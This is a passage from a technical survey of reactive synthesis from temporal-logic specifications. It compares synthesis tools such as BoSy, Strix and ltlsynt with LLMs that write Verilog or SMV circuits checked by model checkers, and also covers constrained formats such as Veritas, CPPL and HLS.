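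For any LTL specification, either a correct circuit or a winning strategy for the environment exists, but never both. BoSy searches for both in parallel, as *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* (2016) explains, and bounds the size of the environment's strategy too. Without this second search, the tool would have to keep raising n until it reached a size at which failure proves unrealizability. Schewe and Finkbeiner derive such a size for an automaton with m states, which is m^(2m+2) times the number of input combinations. This is about 4.2 million states for the original arbiter specification, although its smallest solution has only two.

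To repair the specification, the engineer can add the assumption that clients hold their requests until they get a grant. For client 1 this is G ((r1 ∧ ¬g1) → X r1), and client 2 has a matching formula. The five requirements then only have to hold if the two assumptions do. One state is still too few, since clients that request in every cycle satisfy the assumptions. One solution with two states is:

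```verilog
module arbiter (input clk, input r1, input r2, output g1, output g2);
  reg s = 0;
  assign g1 = r1 & (~r2 | ~s);
  assign g2 = r2 & (~r1 | s);
  always @(posedge clk) s <= ~s;
endmodule
```

A client that requests alone gets the bus at once. If both request, s determines which one gets it, and the other has priority in the next cycle. Most engineers would have had something close to this in mind from the start, but reaching it took four more formulas, and the first two made the problem unsolvable.

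Synthesis becomes harder still if the arbiter has two separate parts, each of which sees only its own client's requests. Pnueli and Rosner showed that no algorithm can decide realizability in this setting. Bounded synthesis still works for any fixed number of states, because the search remains finite. Repeating the search with more states each time can find a solution if one exists, but may otherwise run forever.

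### Solving a game instead

Most other tools look for the circuit by solving a game. Strix, which won the LTL tracks of SYNTCOMP in 2018 and 2019, and ltlsynt, the 2025 winner according to *Natural Synthesis*, both translate the specification into a deterministic automaton and use its states as the positions in the game. In each round the environment chooses the inputs, then the circuit chooses the outputs, and these choices determine the next position. The game never ends. Each move has a number, and the circuit wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even, which makes this a parity game. A winning strategy for the circuit translates directly into a netlist, and one for the environment proves that the specification is unrealizable.

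*Practical Synthesis of Reactive Systems from LTL Specifications via Parity Games* (Luttenberger, Meyer and Sickert, 2019) demonstrates Strix on the same two-client arbiter. Its game labels each move 0 or 1. A move gets a 0 when it completes a round in which each client in turn has had no open request, so if a client waits forever, every move from some point on gets a 1. Strix builds the game's positions as it explores them. The starting position leads to three new ones, in which client 1, client 2 or both are waiting. Strix explores the first two and finds a winning strategy that never enters the third, so it doesn't have to build the rest of the game. When both clients request at once, the strategy gives the bus to one of them without specifying which, and that freedom can help make the circuit smaller.

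Game solvers generally scale better than bounded synthesis, but their circuits can be larger than necessary because they inherit the structure of the automaton. On the stricter arbiter, the game-based tool Acacia reached five clients, while BoSy's encodings stopped at three or four. On one buffer controller, Acacia reached five and BoSy's encodings stopped at two. For one component of a bus controller, Finkbeiner and Klein found that the game-based method produced 14 states and bounded synthesis produced 7, the minimum. Faymonville and colleagues also found that BoSy's circuits were much smaller than Acacia's on the problems that both could solve.

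BoSy guarantees only that the number of states is minimal, which doesn't always minimise the number of gates. On some specifications, Luttenberger and colleagues got smaller circuits by preserving the structure of the formula than by first minimising the number of states.

### The AMBA bus arbiter

In 2007 Roderick Bloem and colleagues tried synthesis on a real industrial design, the arbiter for the Advanced High-performance Bus. The bus is part of AMBA, the chip designer ARM's standard for connecting processor cores, memories and other parts of a chip. Up to 16 "masters" can request the bus, and some transfers come in bursts that the arbiter must not interrupt, so the problem is considerably more complex than the two-client version.

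They solved a game for a restricted class of specifications known as GR(1), which have the form

```
(G F p1 ∧ … ∧ G F pm) → (G F q1 ∧ … ∧ G F qn)
```

In words, if each assumption p about the environment holds infinitely often, then so does each guarantee q by the circuit. For this class, the effort grows with the square of the number of states on the board. This avoids the doubly exponential step, although the board can still become very large. *Anzu*, by Jobstmann, Galler and colleagues, describes the accompanying tool, which writes its result as a Verilog module.

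The specification has four groups of assumptions and eleven groups of guarantees. One of the guarantees is fairness, which the AMBA standard doesn't require. A fixed-priority arbiter would conform to the standard, but without the fairness formula the synthesised arbiter wouldn't have had to serve any master.

Bloem and colleagues (2011) report that synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The circuits worked with masters and clients that the team had written by hand. The synthesised circuit was about the same size as a manual implementation for one master but about a hundred times larger for ten, while the manual design hardly grew. An engineer can see that every master needs the same treatment and write the logic once, whereas the tool solved each size from scratch. Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov later addressed this in *Parameterized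 Synthesis Case Study* (2014) by synthesising a single-master component that can be copied to form a ring of any length.

The effort also depended on how the team phrased the specification. Adding one signal that did not change the required behaviour considerably increased the number of masters the tool could handle. So a user who wants results from a large specification needs to know something about how the tool works, which weakens the claim that designers can concentrate on *what* the circuit should do.

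In the study, the specification was short and easier to change than a manual Verilog implementation, and staff at ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in a preliminary version. But the standard left many aspects of the arbiter undefined, so the team had long discussions about how to interpret it. Mistakes in the formulas were easy to notice because they made the specification unrealizable or the circuit behave nonsensically, but their causes were hard to find.

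### The guarantee and why few companies use it

If a synthesis tool works correctly and returns a circuit, every run of that circuit satisfies the specification. The trusted base includes the translation into an automaton, the solver or game algorithm, the program that extracts the circuit, and usually a program that simplifies the gates. A bug in any of these could produce a wrong circuit. However, if the solver's only error is to report that n states are too few when they are enough, BoSy goes on to a larger n and may return a circuit that is correct but not minimal.

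A separate model checker can check the finished circuit, so most of these programs no longer need to be trusted. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, ran such a check on 396 circuits produced by ltlsynt. The checker confirmed 354 and found no errors, but it ran out of time on the other 42, each of which ltlsynt had built within the same ten-minute limit. Confidence in those 42 still depends on trusting ltlsynt.

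Checks of this kind don't catch gaps in the specification, such as the one that permits the alternating arbiter. Model checking is useful even with a few critical properties, because an engineer has designed the circuit with the rest in mind, but synthesis needs formulas that cover everything that matters. Assumptions add another risk. Bloem and colleagues point out that their circuits can behave arbitrarily once the environment violates an assumption, so a single faulty master could make the arbiter useless for all the others.

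*Natural Synthesis* attributes the limited use of synthesis in industry mainly to its reputation for complexity and the lack of tools that scale to industrial designs. The AMBA results support the second point, since synthesizing an arbiter for twelve masters took 21 hours and the standard allows 16 masters. But I doubt faster algorithms alone would be enough for wider use.

Luttenberger and colleagues note that finished specifications are rare in practice, and designers revise theirs many times. Each revision produces a new circuit, and Bloem and colleagues found the gates too complicated to modify by hand. They also think synthesis mainly suits control logic such as arbiters, and expect engineers to keep writing the parts of a chip that move and transform data.

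## Language models against synthesis tools on competition problems

Like the synthesis tools BoSy and ltlsynt, an LLM can try to write a circuit that satisfies a temporal-logic specification. A model checker then decides whether the LLM's circuit is correct. In 2026 two teams compared LLMs with synthesis tools on problems from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition (SYNTCOMP) and reached conflicting conclusions. The competition's winner, ltlsynt, solved far more problems than GPT-5 in one experiment but fewer than GPT-5.5 in the other.

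### Earlier neural networks

The first neural networks for this task were small and trained from scratch. In 2021 Frederik Schmitt and colleagues trained one to turn specifications with at most five inputs and outputs into circuits, and a follow-up repaired faulty circuits in a similar way. Böttger (2023), in *Synthesizing Verifiable Code for Large Specifications Using Few-Shot Learning*, tried general-purpose LLMs instead. Synthesis tools run out of time as a problem grows, so Böttger showed GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 one or two small versions of a problem solved in Verilog, asked for a larger version, and passed the answer to a model checker.

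The best scores were 5 out of 5 problems when the examples were small versions that Böttger had written by hand, 4 out of 15 when they were BoSy's circuits, and 3 out of 23 when they were Strix's. Whenever an answer was correct, Böttger added it to the examples and doubled the size. For a circuit that shifts bits, this worked up to size 512, whereas Strix solved none of the problems beyond size 8. But only seven problems received a correct answer, and nearly all of them were simple, including one that can be solved by a circuit whose output is always 0.

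### GPT-5 and Qwen against ltlsynt

Egolf and colleagues used the 433 competition problems labeled "realizable", to avoid confusing the LLMs with problems that have no solution. ltlsynt had 10 minutes per problem on a four-core machine. It produced 396 circuits, in 4.6 seconds on average, ran out of time on 34 problems and crashed on 3. GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, at its medium reasoning setting with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, could keep trying for 10 minutes, but every attempt used the same prompt, with no feedback on what was wrong with the last answer. The model checker nuXmv checked all the answers.

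Both LLMs did the whole set twice, in two different formats. AIGER, the competition's own format, describes a circuit as a list of numbered signals. The alternating arbiter that bounded synthesis finds looks like this:

```
aag 3 2 1 2 0
2
4
6 7
7
6
```

The header counts 3 signals, 2 inputs, 1 register, 2 outputs and no "and" gates. Even numbers are signals, and the odd number after each one is its negation. The line `6 7` is therefore a register that always takes the opposite of its current value, and the last two lines are g1 and g2. SMV, the input language of nuXmv, describes the same circuit with names and formulas:

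```
MODULE main
IVAR r1 : boolean; r2 : boolean;
VAR s : boolean;
DEFINE g1 := !s; g2 := s;
ASSIGN init(s) := FALSE; next(s) := !s;
```

Qwen solved 50 problems in SMV and 4 in AIGER. GPT-5 did much better, but the format mattered a lot for it too:

| GPT-5's result | SMV | AIGER |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 229 | 150 |
| Reached the token limit | 72 | 90 |
| Syntax error | 51 | 145 |
| Violates the specification | 40 | 48 |
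| Model checker ran out of time | 41 | 0 |

Syntax errors account for most of the difference between the columns. One wrong number can make an AIGER file invalid, and an LLM has to keep track of every number in the file.

A drawback of SMV is that it can describe systems that aren't circuits. A file can describe a system that gets stuck, which has no infinite runs and so trivially satisfies every formula. It can also leave the next state undetermined. Egolf and colleagues set nuXmv to rule out systems that get stuck, and separately checked that every accepted answer had exactly one next state. The second check timed out on four of GPT-5's answers, which they confirmed by reading.

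Qwen gained little from repeated attempts. One success in SMV took 135 tries. When the 10 minutes ran out on the problems it failed, the model checker had not finished checking 276 of Qwen's last answers. Egolf and colleagues later checked them and found all 276 wrong, about half because of syntax errors.

Even if every SMV answer from GPT-5 that hit the token limit, had a syntax error or timed out in the model checker had been correct, GPT-5 would have solved 393 problems, still three fewer than ltlsynt. But much of the gap could come from the set-up, since only 40 of GPT-5's SMV answers were readable circuits that were provably wrong.

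ltlsynt solved 143 problems that neither LLM solved in either format, and the LLMs solved five that ltlsynt didn't. Egolf and colleagues suggest running both kinds of tool in parallel.

### A loop with a model checker

Bernd Finkbeiner, co-inventor of bounded synthesis and supervisor of Böttger's thesis, is one of the seven researchers behind *Natural Synthesis*, which appeared two months later. The team used all 1,586 problems in the competition's set and removed their names, comments and descriptions. The LLMs wrote Verilog, and they got a chance to correct their mistakes:

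1. The LLM reads the specification in TLSF, with its parameters and shorthand intact, and writes a Verilog module.
2. Yosys translates the module into AIGER, and a converter turns the AIGER file into nuXmv's input language.
3. nuXmv checks the circuit with an algorithm called IC3, which tries to assemble an inductive invariant from many small facts about the states the circuit can reach. It has 10 minutes and 32 GB of memory.
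4. If nuXmv proves the specification, the problem is solved. If it finds a counterexample, the LLM gets the counterexample with an instruction to repair the module, and the new version goes back to step 2.

One of the problems is a completion detector. It has 27 clients, each with an input that it sets to 1 when it finishes. The output `allFinished` may be 1 only when every client has finished since the last time it was 1, and it must eventually become 1 if they all do. A solution from the paper, slightly shortened, is:

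```verilog
module solution (input clk, input [26:0] finished, output allFinished);
  reg [26:0] seen = 27'b0;
  wire [26:0] now = seen | finished;
  assign allFinished = &now;
  always @(posedge clk) seen <= allFinished ? 27'b0 : now;
endmodule
```

The register `seen` has one bit per client, and `&now` is 1 when all 27 bits are 1. Suppose the LLM had not cleared the register and had written `seen <= now` in the last line. nuXmv could then return a run in which all the clients finish in the first cycle and none in the second, but `allFinished` is 1 in both. Such a run points quite directly to the missing reset.

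The example also suggests why Verilog suits this task. Any correct circuit has to remember which clients have finished, because different sets require different behaviour later. There are 2^27 − 1 sets with at least one client missing, so the smallest correct circuit has about 134 million states. A method that lists states individually has to list all of them, while the Verilog needs only a single 27-bit register. *Natural Synthesis* describes short notation for both the specification and the circuit as a key part of the method, because it leaves the LLM more room to reason.

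The team splits the specification into one check per guarantee. The smaller checks are easier for nuXmv, and the feedback to the LLM can identify which guarantee failed.

### Proving that no circuit exists

The prompt tells the LLM to decide for itself whether a specification is realizable. If it isn't, the LLM has to write a module called `environment` instead of `solution`, with the inputs and outputs swapped. For the arbiter that must grant every request but may never grant without one, the two simultaneous requests that defeat every circuit would look like this:

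```verilog
module environment (input clk, input g1, input g2, output r1, output r2);
  reg first = 1;
  assign r1 = first;
  assign r2 = first;
  always @(posedge clk) first <= 0;
endmodule
```

nuXmv then has to prove that every run of this module violates the specification, whatever the grants are. If the specification has assumptions, the environment must also satisfy all of them, because a circuit owes nothing once an assumption fails. Some strategies are even simpler. The documentation of Spot, the software library that includes ltlsynt, gives the example "eventually a", where a is an input. An environment that keeps a at 0 defeats every circuit.

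In the usual game, the environment moves first in each cycle, so r1 may depend on earlier grants but not on the current one. If the only requirement is that g1 always equals r1, a circuit can satisfy it by copying its input. But an environment that could see the current g1 would set r1 to the opposite and appear to prove the specification unrealizable. This rule appears in neither the prompt nor the checking scripts in *Natural Synthesis*. The LLMs may well have followed it every time, and a simple search for paths from inputs to outputs that bypass the registers would show whether they did. Without that search, the verdicts of "unrealizable" are a little less certain than the circuits.

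### What the loop solved

Both LLMs ran at their highest reasoning settings, with up to two rounds of feedback:

| Problems solved, out of 1,586 | First attempt | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

In the competition, which allowed an hour per problem, ltlsynt solved 1,297 problems and the runner-up, SemML, solved 1,295. GPT-5.5 solved more than either tool before it received any counterexamples, while Gemini overtook them only after receiving counterexamples. GPT-5.5's first attempts include 640 circuits and 752 environment strategies.

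Each model corrected about 30% of its failures after the first round of feedback. After the second, GPT-5.5 corrected about 13% and Gemini about 16%. Some of this improvement might have happened without the feedback, since an LLM that tries again will sometimes succeed. The experiment did not test retries without counterexamples, so it is unclear how much the counterexamples helped.

Reasoning had a much larger effect than feedback. The team also ran first attempts at lower settings:

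| Reasoning setting | GPT-5.5: solved | GPT-5.5: average reasoning tokens | Gemini 3.1 Pro: solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro: average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 123 | 0 | – | – |
| Low | 911 | 1,025 | 630 | 1,082 |
| Medium | 1,287 | 3,450 | 903 | 3,490 |
| High | 1,378 | 5,343 | 1,193 | 14,841 |
| Extra high | 1,392 | 6,892 | – | – |

Without reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 solved fewer than one problem in twelve. The gains from more reasoning shrink at the highest levels, where the last increase used about 1,500 extra tokens per problem and produced only 14 more solutions.

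### Why the conclusions differ

The comparison in *Natural Synthesis* overstates the conflict. Its table lists GPT-5's result from the earlier experiment as 229 out of 1,586, or 14%, and the workshop abstract repeats the figure. But GPT-5 attempted only 433 of those problems and solved 53% of them.

Leaving out the unrealizable problems gives a fairer figure for GPT-5.5. If its 752 environment strategies are all valid, at most 834 of the 1,586 problems are realizable. It solved 640 of these on its first attempt, or at least 77%. The two sets of problems still differ, since many of the 834 have no official label and may be harder than the 433 that do. Even so, 77% against 53% is a real improvement, though much smaller than the difference between 88% and 14% that the table implies.

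*Natural Synthesis* gives four reasons for its different conclusion: it included unrealizable problems, asked for Verilog, returned counterexamples and allowed more reasoning. Format clearly matters, because GPT-5 solved 50% more problems in SMV than in AIGER. But nobody has run the same model in both SMV and Verilog, so the benefit of Verilog over SMV is a guess. Counterexamples can't explain why GPT-5.5 beats ltlsynt, because GPT-5.5 was already ahead without them.

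The reasoning budget probably explains less than the table of settings suggests. In SMV, GPT-5 produced an average of 8,930 output tokens per problem, more than GPT-5.5 used for reasoning at its highest setting. At medium, the setting used for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 solved 1,287 problems with an average of 3,450 reasoning tokens. GPT-5's token limit cut off 72 answers, but GPT-5.5's more efficient use of tokens seems to have had a larger effect. *Natural Synthesis* does not include GPT-5.5 being eight months newer among its four reasons, although elsewhere it credits advances in reasoning models.

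The two experiments are compatible. GPT-5, with one attempt and an awkward format, did clearly worse than ltlsynt on realizable problems, while GPT-5.5, using Verilog, did better than ltlsynt on the full set.

### A stronger synthesis tool

Winning the competition didn't make ltlsynt the best tool available. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, ran four tools on the 2025 problems with 30 minutes for each. (Their count is 1,585, one fewer than in *Natural Synthesis*.) The table shows how many problems three of them solved when they only had to decide whether a circuit exists, and when they had to produce one in AIGER:

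| Tool | Decision only | AIGER |
|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 |

The earlier SemML came second in 2025 partly because new problems in the set triggered a crash that was easy to fix. GPT-5.5's first attempts are about level with SemML 2.0. After two rounds of feedback, it has a substantial lead of 55 problems on the decision task, though this is smaller than its 170-problem lead over ltlsynt in the competition. All four tools solved 924 of the problems in under 10 seconds each, so the ranking depends mostly on the few hundred that remain. Combined, the tools solved 1,457 different problems, ten fewer than GPT-5.5 with feedback.

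The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the LLMs. Křetínský and colleagues note that SYNTCOMP evaluates solutions only for realizable problems. A tool can therefore answer "unrealizable" without supplying a strategy, whereas GPT-5.5 had to supply one that passed the model checker.

Like Strix, SemML explores only part of the game. It uses a machine-learning model to predict which moves are likely to win and explores those first. A bad prediction slows the search but can't produce a wrong circuit, because the ordinary game-solving algorithm still has to confirm that the strategy wins.

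Both LLM experiments predate the 2026 competition, whose results were scheduled for presentation on 25 July at SYNT (2026), the field's annual workshop. The experiments' scores are for models and tools from spring 2026 or earlier.

### Public problems in large families

*The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (2019) lists a public library of problems among the competition's aims, so the specifications could easily be in the LLMs' training data. This affects how well the scores predict success on unpublished specifications, but it doesn't weaken the proofs.

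Removing names and comments only partly helps, because signal names such as `allFinished` give away a lot. Böttger tested this on a multiplexer, a circuit that connects one of several inputs to its output. With the signals renamed to a and b, both LLMs still solved the problem without any example, and PaLM 2 named its module `mux16`. Böttger also searched briefly through public training data and found no such specification next to matching Verilog. The models had apparently worked out the kind of circuit from the formula alone. However, this was only one very common circuit, and the same test on the full competition set would be more informative.

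The problems also aren't independent of each other. The completion detector appears in the set ten times, with different numbers of clients. An LLM that understands it can probably solve all ten, while a synthesis tool starts again at each size and eventually runs out of time. *Natural Synthesis* identifies 57 such families and keeps only the largest version of each. On these, ltlsynt and SemML each solved 19, Gemini 38 on average, and GPT-5.5 41. The advantage of LLMs is therefore greatest when a problem is difficult because it is big. It is weaker evidence of how well they handle specifications that are short and subtle.

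### Time, money and unfinished proofs

No comparison of this kind gives both sides equal resources. ltlsynt runs on an ordinary processor, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what GPT-5 runs on. On the problems it solved in SMV, GPT-5 took 107 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 for ltlsynt. The 433 queries cost $39.58, or about 9 cents each. *Natural Synthesis* reports that a single call to GPT-5.5 on a hard problem takes about 4 minutes, and that one pass through the whole set uses 11 million reasoning tokens. Gemini used 24 million and solved fewer problems. These costs are small next to the price of an engineer's time or a chip revision, so they matter mainly for easy problems, which a synthesis tool solves almost instantly.

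The model checker is a more serious limit, even though checking a circuit is much easier in theory than synthesizing one. *Natural Synthesis* reports that a significant fraction of its unsolved problems are ones where nuXmv didn't finish, so some of those circuits may be correct. GPT-5 had 41 such answers in SMV, and a second run of 10 minutes for each didn't settle any of them.

An unfinished check leaves more doubt about the LLM circuits than about the 42 ltlsynt circuits that nuXmv couldn't confirm, because LLMs don't use a sound synthesis method. If LLMs keep improving at large specifications, more of their circuits will stay unverified unless model checkers improve too.

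When the check does finish, the trusted base consists of the specification, the software that translates it, nuXmv and, for Verilog, Yosys. Verilog seems to suit LLMs best, but it adds Yosys to the trusted base because it needs more translation than AIGER, which already describes a circuit in terms of gates and registers.

### One circuit for every size

Since the LLMs seemed to recognise patterns that don't depend on size, the team also asked them for a single module that works for any number of clients. This takes only a small change in Verilog, where the completion detector gets a parameter `n` in its header and its signals have n bits instead of 27. The general problem, parameterized synthesis, is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. The team found no existing tool mature enough to compare against.

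Averaged over three runs, Gemini solved 35.0 of the 57 families on the first attempt and 38.3 with feedback. GPT-5.5 solved 35.7 with or without feedback. These scores are only slightly lower than those for the largest fixed size, so writing the general version is apparently not much harder for an LLM than writing a large specific one.

But "solved" has a weaker meaning here, because each circuit was proved correct only for the values of n that were tested. Checking a circuit for every n at once is also undecidable, so the team ran nuXmv separately on particular values, up to the largest in the competition set. A counterexample at any of these values shows that the circuit is wrong.

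Suppose an LLM writes an arbiter that grants the bus to each client in turn and tracks whose turn it is in a five-bit register. The register counts from 0 to 31, so the arbiter is correct for up to 32 clients. With 33, the count returns to 0 before it reaches the last client, which then waits forever. If the arbiter were tested with at most 32 clients, every check would pass. Testing only some sizes can therefore miss bugs, just as simulating only some inputs can.

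Because the general problem is undecidable, no method works for every design, but individual designs can still be proved correct. For the completion detector, a short proof rests on the fact that bit i of `seen` is 1 exactly when client i has finished since the last time `allFinished` was 1. This holds at the start, every clock cycle preserves it, and the reasoning is the same for any n. An engineer could write this proof once and check it with a proof assistant to guarantee correctness for all sizes.

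## Fixed rules that write the Verilog

In several systems, the LLM writes something simpler or stricter than Verilog, and a rule-based program translates it into Verilog. Because the program applies the same rules every time, some kinds of mistake can't occur in its output. The LLM still determines what the circuit computes, so its mistakes about that carry over into the Verilog.

### A circuit as a list of clauses

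*Veritas* (Basu Roy, Knechtel and colleagues, 2025) trained a small LLM to describe circuits in conjunctive normal form (CNF), the usual input format of SAT solvers. In CNF, a clause is a list of variables, some negated, joined by "or" (∨). A formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", so it is true only if every clause is true.

A gate that computes c = a AND b takes three clauses:

```
(¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c)      if a and b are both 1, then c is 1
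(a ∨ ¬c)           if c is 1, then a is 1
(b ∨ ¬c)           if c is 1, then b is 1
```

Exactly four of the eight ways to assign 0 or 1 to a, b and c make all three clauses true, and these are the four rows of the gate's truth table. For a larger circuit, every internal wire gets its own variable, and the formula contains the clauses of all the gates. This method, called the Tseytin transformation, needs two to four clauses for each basic gate.

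To save tokens, Veritas mostly uses a shorter notation with one formula per gate, such as c ↔ (a ∧ b), where ↔ means both sides have the same value. A standard procedure expands these formulas into clauses. A five-bit adder takes about three times as many tokens in clauses as in the short notation.

The second output of the fixed-priority arbiter, g2, would need two formulas, n ↔ ¬r1 and g2 ↔ (r2 ∧ n). ABC, a free logic synthesis and verification tool, converts the LLM's output into a plain list of gates:

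```
INPUT(r1)
INPUT(r2)
OUTPUT(g2)
n = NOT(r1)
g2 = AND(r2, n)
```

A script then rewrites each gate as a line of Verilog, here `assign n = ~r1;` and `assign g2 = r2 & n;`, and neither step uses an LLM.

### What Veritas solved

The LLM is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is small enough to run without a graphics processor. Basu Roy and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,049 examples, each pairing a circuit's description with its formulas. The circuits were adders and subtractors of two to four bits, multiplexers with up to 16 inputs, and decoders with up to 32 outputs. The team ran synthesis with different settings to get several gate-level versions of each circuit.

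The team tested 132 prompts for the same types and sizes of circuit and reports that every adder, subtractor and multiplexer was equivalent to its reference. It gives no equivalence figure for the decoders. The team also built a small arithmetic unit from generated modules, but connected them according to its own block diagram.

The comparison with other systems used a handful of circuits, such as a four-bit adder and a decoder with 32 outputs:

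| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGen (2 billion parameters) | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| RTLCoder (7 billion, compressed to 4 bits) | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Veritas (3 billion) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Veritas got all ten of its prompts right, but with so few prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The baselines are also weak, because both are small models that write Verilog directly and neither had been trained specifically on these few circuits. A current frontier model would rarely fail on a four-bit adder, since the best ones solve nearly all of VerilogEval, where most problems are harder.

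### Is it correct by construction?

Basu Roy and colleagues call the resulting Verilog "correct-by-construction" and say that the method needs no testbench or formal check afterwards. If ABC and the script work, the Verilog does compute the function that the formulas define. But the formulas come from the LLM, and the method doesn't check them against what the user asked for.

If the LLM omits the first client and writes g2 ↔ r2, the formula is still well-formed, and the conversion correctly turns it into a wire that lets both clients use the bus at once. If the LLM gets every sign wrong in the three clauses for the AND gate, it writes (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), (¬a ∨ c) and (¬b ∨ c), which are the correct clauses for an OR gate.

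The clauses can also fail to define a circuit. Without (b ∨ ¬c), the AND gate's output could be either 0 or 1 when a is 1 and b is 0, and a converter would have to reject the formula or pick a value. The paper requires that the clauses be satisfiable and match the intended function. Satisfiability doesn't ensure that they define a circuit, because one consistent combination of values is enough to satisfy them, while a circuit needs exactly one output for every input. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the clauses matching the intended function, which nobody has proved for a new circuit.

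In the experiments, the team compared the LLM's output with reference designs and used ABC to prove the circuits equivalent. The perfect scores depend on those checks, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. CNF makes the checks convenient because a SAT solver can take the clauses directly, but a new circuit has no reference design to compare with.

### Adding memory

Veritas has been tried only on combinational circuits, which have no registers, so their outputs depend only on the current inputs. Clauses can describe registers too if each register has one variable for its current value and another for its next value, which is how model checkers already represent circuits. The alternating arbiter would be s′ ↔ ¬s, g1 ↔ ¬s and g2 ↔ s, where s′ is the value of s in the next cycle. The converter would have to put a register between s′ and s and set its initial value. Veritas's format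 would also get long quickly, because even a simple 32-bit adder has about 160 gates and each needs a formula.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CPPL*, use a higher-level format that includes registers. The designer declares a module's ports and submodules in Python, and the LLM fills in the rest as a list of operations in JSON, a common data format. For the arbiter, the list would be:

```json
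{ "id": "n",   "op": "not", "args": ["r1"] },
{ "id": "g2v", "op": "and", "args": ["r2", "n"] },
{ "op": "output", "args": { "g1": "r1", "g2": "g2v" } }
```

An addition of any width takes one line. A compiler works out the width of every signal from the declared ports and rejects undefined names, mismatched widths and loops of gates without a register. The LLM gets the error message and up to three chances to correct the list. Once the list passes, CIRCT, an open-source hardware compiler, generates the Verilog.

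Yin and colleagues tested this on 29 RTLLM problems, many of which need registers. Every design compiled. Their scores can be split into three outcomes, shown here as percentages of samples for direct Verilog and then for CPPL:

| Model | Doesn't compile | Compiles but fails the tests | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.8 → 0 | 20.7 → 20.0 | 72.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 → 0 | 28.2 → 21.8 | 67.5 → 78.2 |
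| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8.2 → 0 | 23.9 → 23.2 | 67.9 → 76.8 |

For Claude and Qwen, the gain almost exactly equals the share of samples that previously failed to compile. The share of circuits that compiled but behaved incorrectly hardly changed. Only GPT-5.3-Codex made noticeably fewer errors of that kind. CPPL also had an advantage unrelated to its format, because it used a loop that returned compiler errors to the LLM and the direct runs did not. Such a loop might have fixed many of the Verilog errors too.

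### Grammars and types

Grammar-constrained decoding also rules out syntax errors, but does so while the LLM is writing. A parser tracks the text so far and determines which tokens the grammar allows next. All other tokens get a probability of zero before sampling. The finished text therefore always conforms to the grammar, but *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't cover the program's meaning or whether the LLM ever finishes it.

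The second gap matters in practice because an LLM can keep opening brackets, each of them legal, until it reaches its token limit. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit et al., 2026) presents a decoder that estimates in advance how far each parser state is from a complete text, then steers the LLM towards an ending it can still reach. Every output of the decoder is valid. The paper tests it on JSON, database queries and LTL formulas.

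A grammar of this kind can't track which names exist or how wide each signal is. The table compares what it excludes with what CPPL's compiler excludes:

| Mistake | Grammar | CPPL's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| A missing bracket | Excluded | Excluded |
| A signal that nothing defines | Possible | Excluded |
| A choice between signals of different widths | Possible | Excluded |
| Gates that feed each other without a register | Possible | Excluded |
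| `& ~r1` left out of the arbiter | Possible | Possible |
| A client that waits forever | Possible | Possible |

*Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (Rath, 2026) measured how much each layer of rules adds in a tensor computation language from the same compiler family as CIRCT. The official verifier accepted 52% of the programs written by a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Adding a grammar raised this to 64%, type rules to 74%, and a check on names with up to five retries to 78%. But among the accepted programs that could be compared with a reference program, only 36.4% computed the right function. A stronger model would compute the right function more often than this very small one, but the rules still wouldn't catch its functional errors.

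Typed hardware languages build the rules into the language. Verilog lets a designer add an 8-bit signal to a 16-bit one and silently adjusts the widths. Sparkle, a hardware language built on the proof assistant Lean, rejects the addition, as well as any incomplete list of cases, according to *CktFormalizer* (2026). Sparkle has limited support for signed arithmetic and for designs with more than one clock.

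The best-known alternative to Verilog of this kind is Chisel, in which the designer writes a Scala program that generates the circuit. LLMs are worse at writing it than Verilog. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the same 202 tasks from VerilogEval and RTLLM in six languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced working Verilog for 177 tasks but working Chisel for only 105, because only 123 of its Chisel designs compiled. Of those 123, 85% passed simulation, compared with 88% for Verilog. The designs that passed Chisel's stricter compiler were therefore no more reliable than the Verilog designs, although this comparison is rough because the two groups cover different tasks.

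Lack of training data is a likely reason for the failures. *ReChisel* (2025) estimates that GitHub has about a twentieth as much Chisel as Verilog. It also reports that an LLM can write Chisel about as well as the leading agents write Verilog if it reflects on its errors and tries again.

### From C++ to a circuit

High-level synthesis (HLS) offers a way around the shortage of examples, because LLMs have seen far more C++ than Verilog. Swaroopa, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automatic Register Transfer Logic Generation*, gave an LLM a description and the outline of a C++ function and had it fill in the body. Vitis HLS, a tool from the chip company AMD, then produced the Verilog. For the arbiter, the finished function would be:

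```cpp
void arbiter(ap_uint<1> r1, ap_uint<1> r2,
             ap_uint<1>& g1, ap_uint<1>& g2) {
  #pragma HLS INTERFACE ap_none port=g1
  #pragma HLS INTERFACE ap_none port=g2
  #pragma HLS INTERFACE ap_ctrl_none port=return
  g1 = r1;
  g2 = r2 & ~r1;
}
```

The `#pragma` lines are instructions to the tool. They stop it from adding control signals, so the module has the plain ports that VerilogEval's testbenches expect. The benchmark was 70 combinational problems from VerilogEval, with 20 samples for each:

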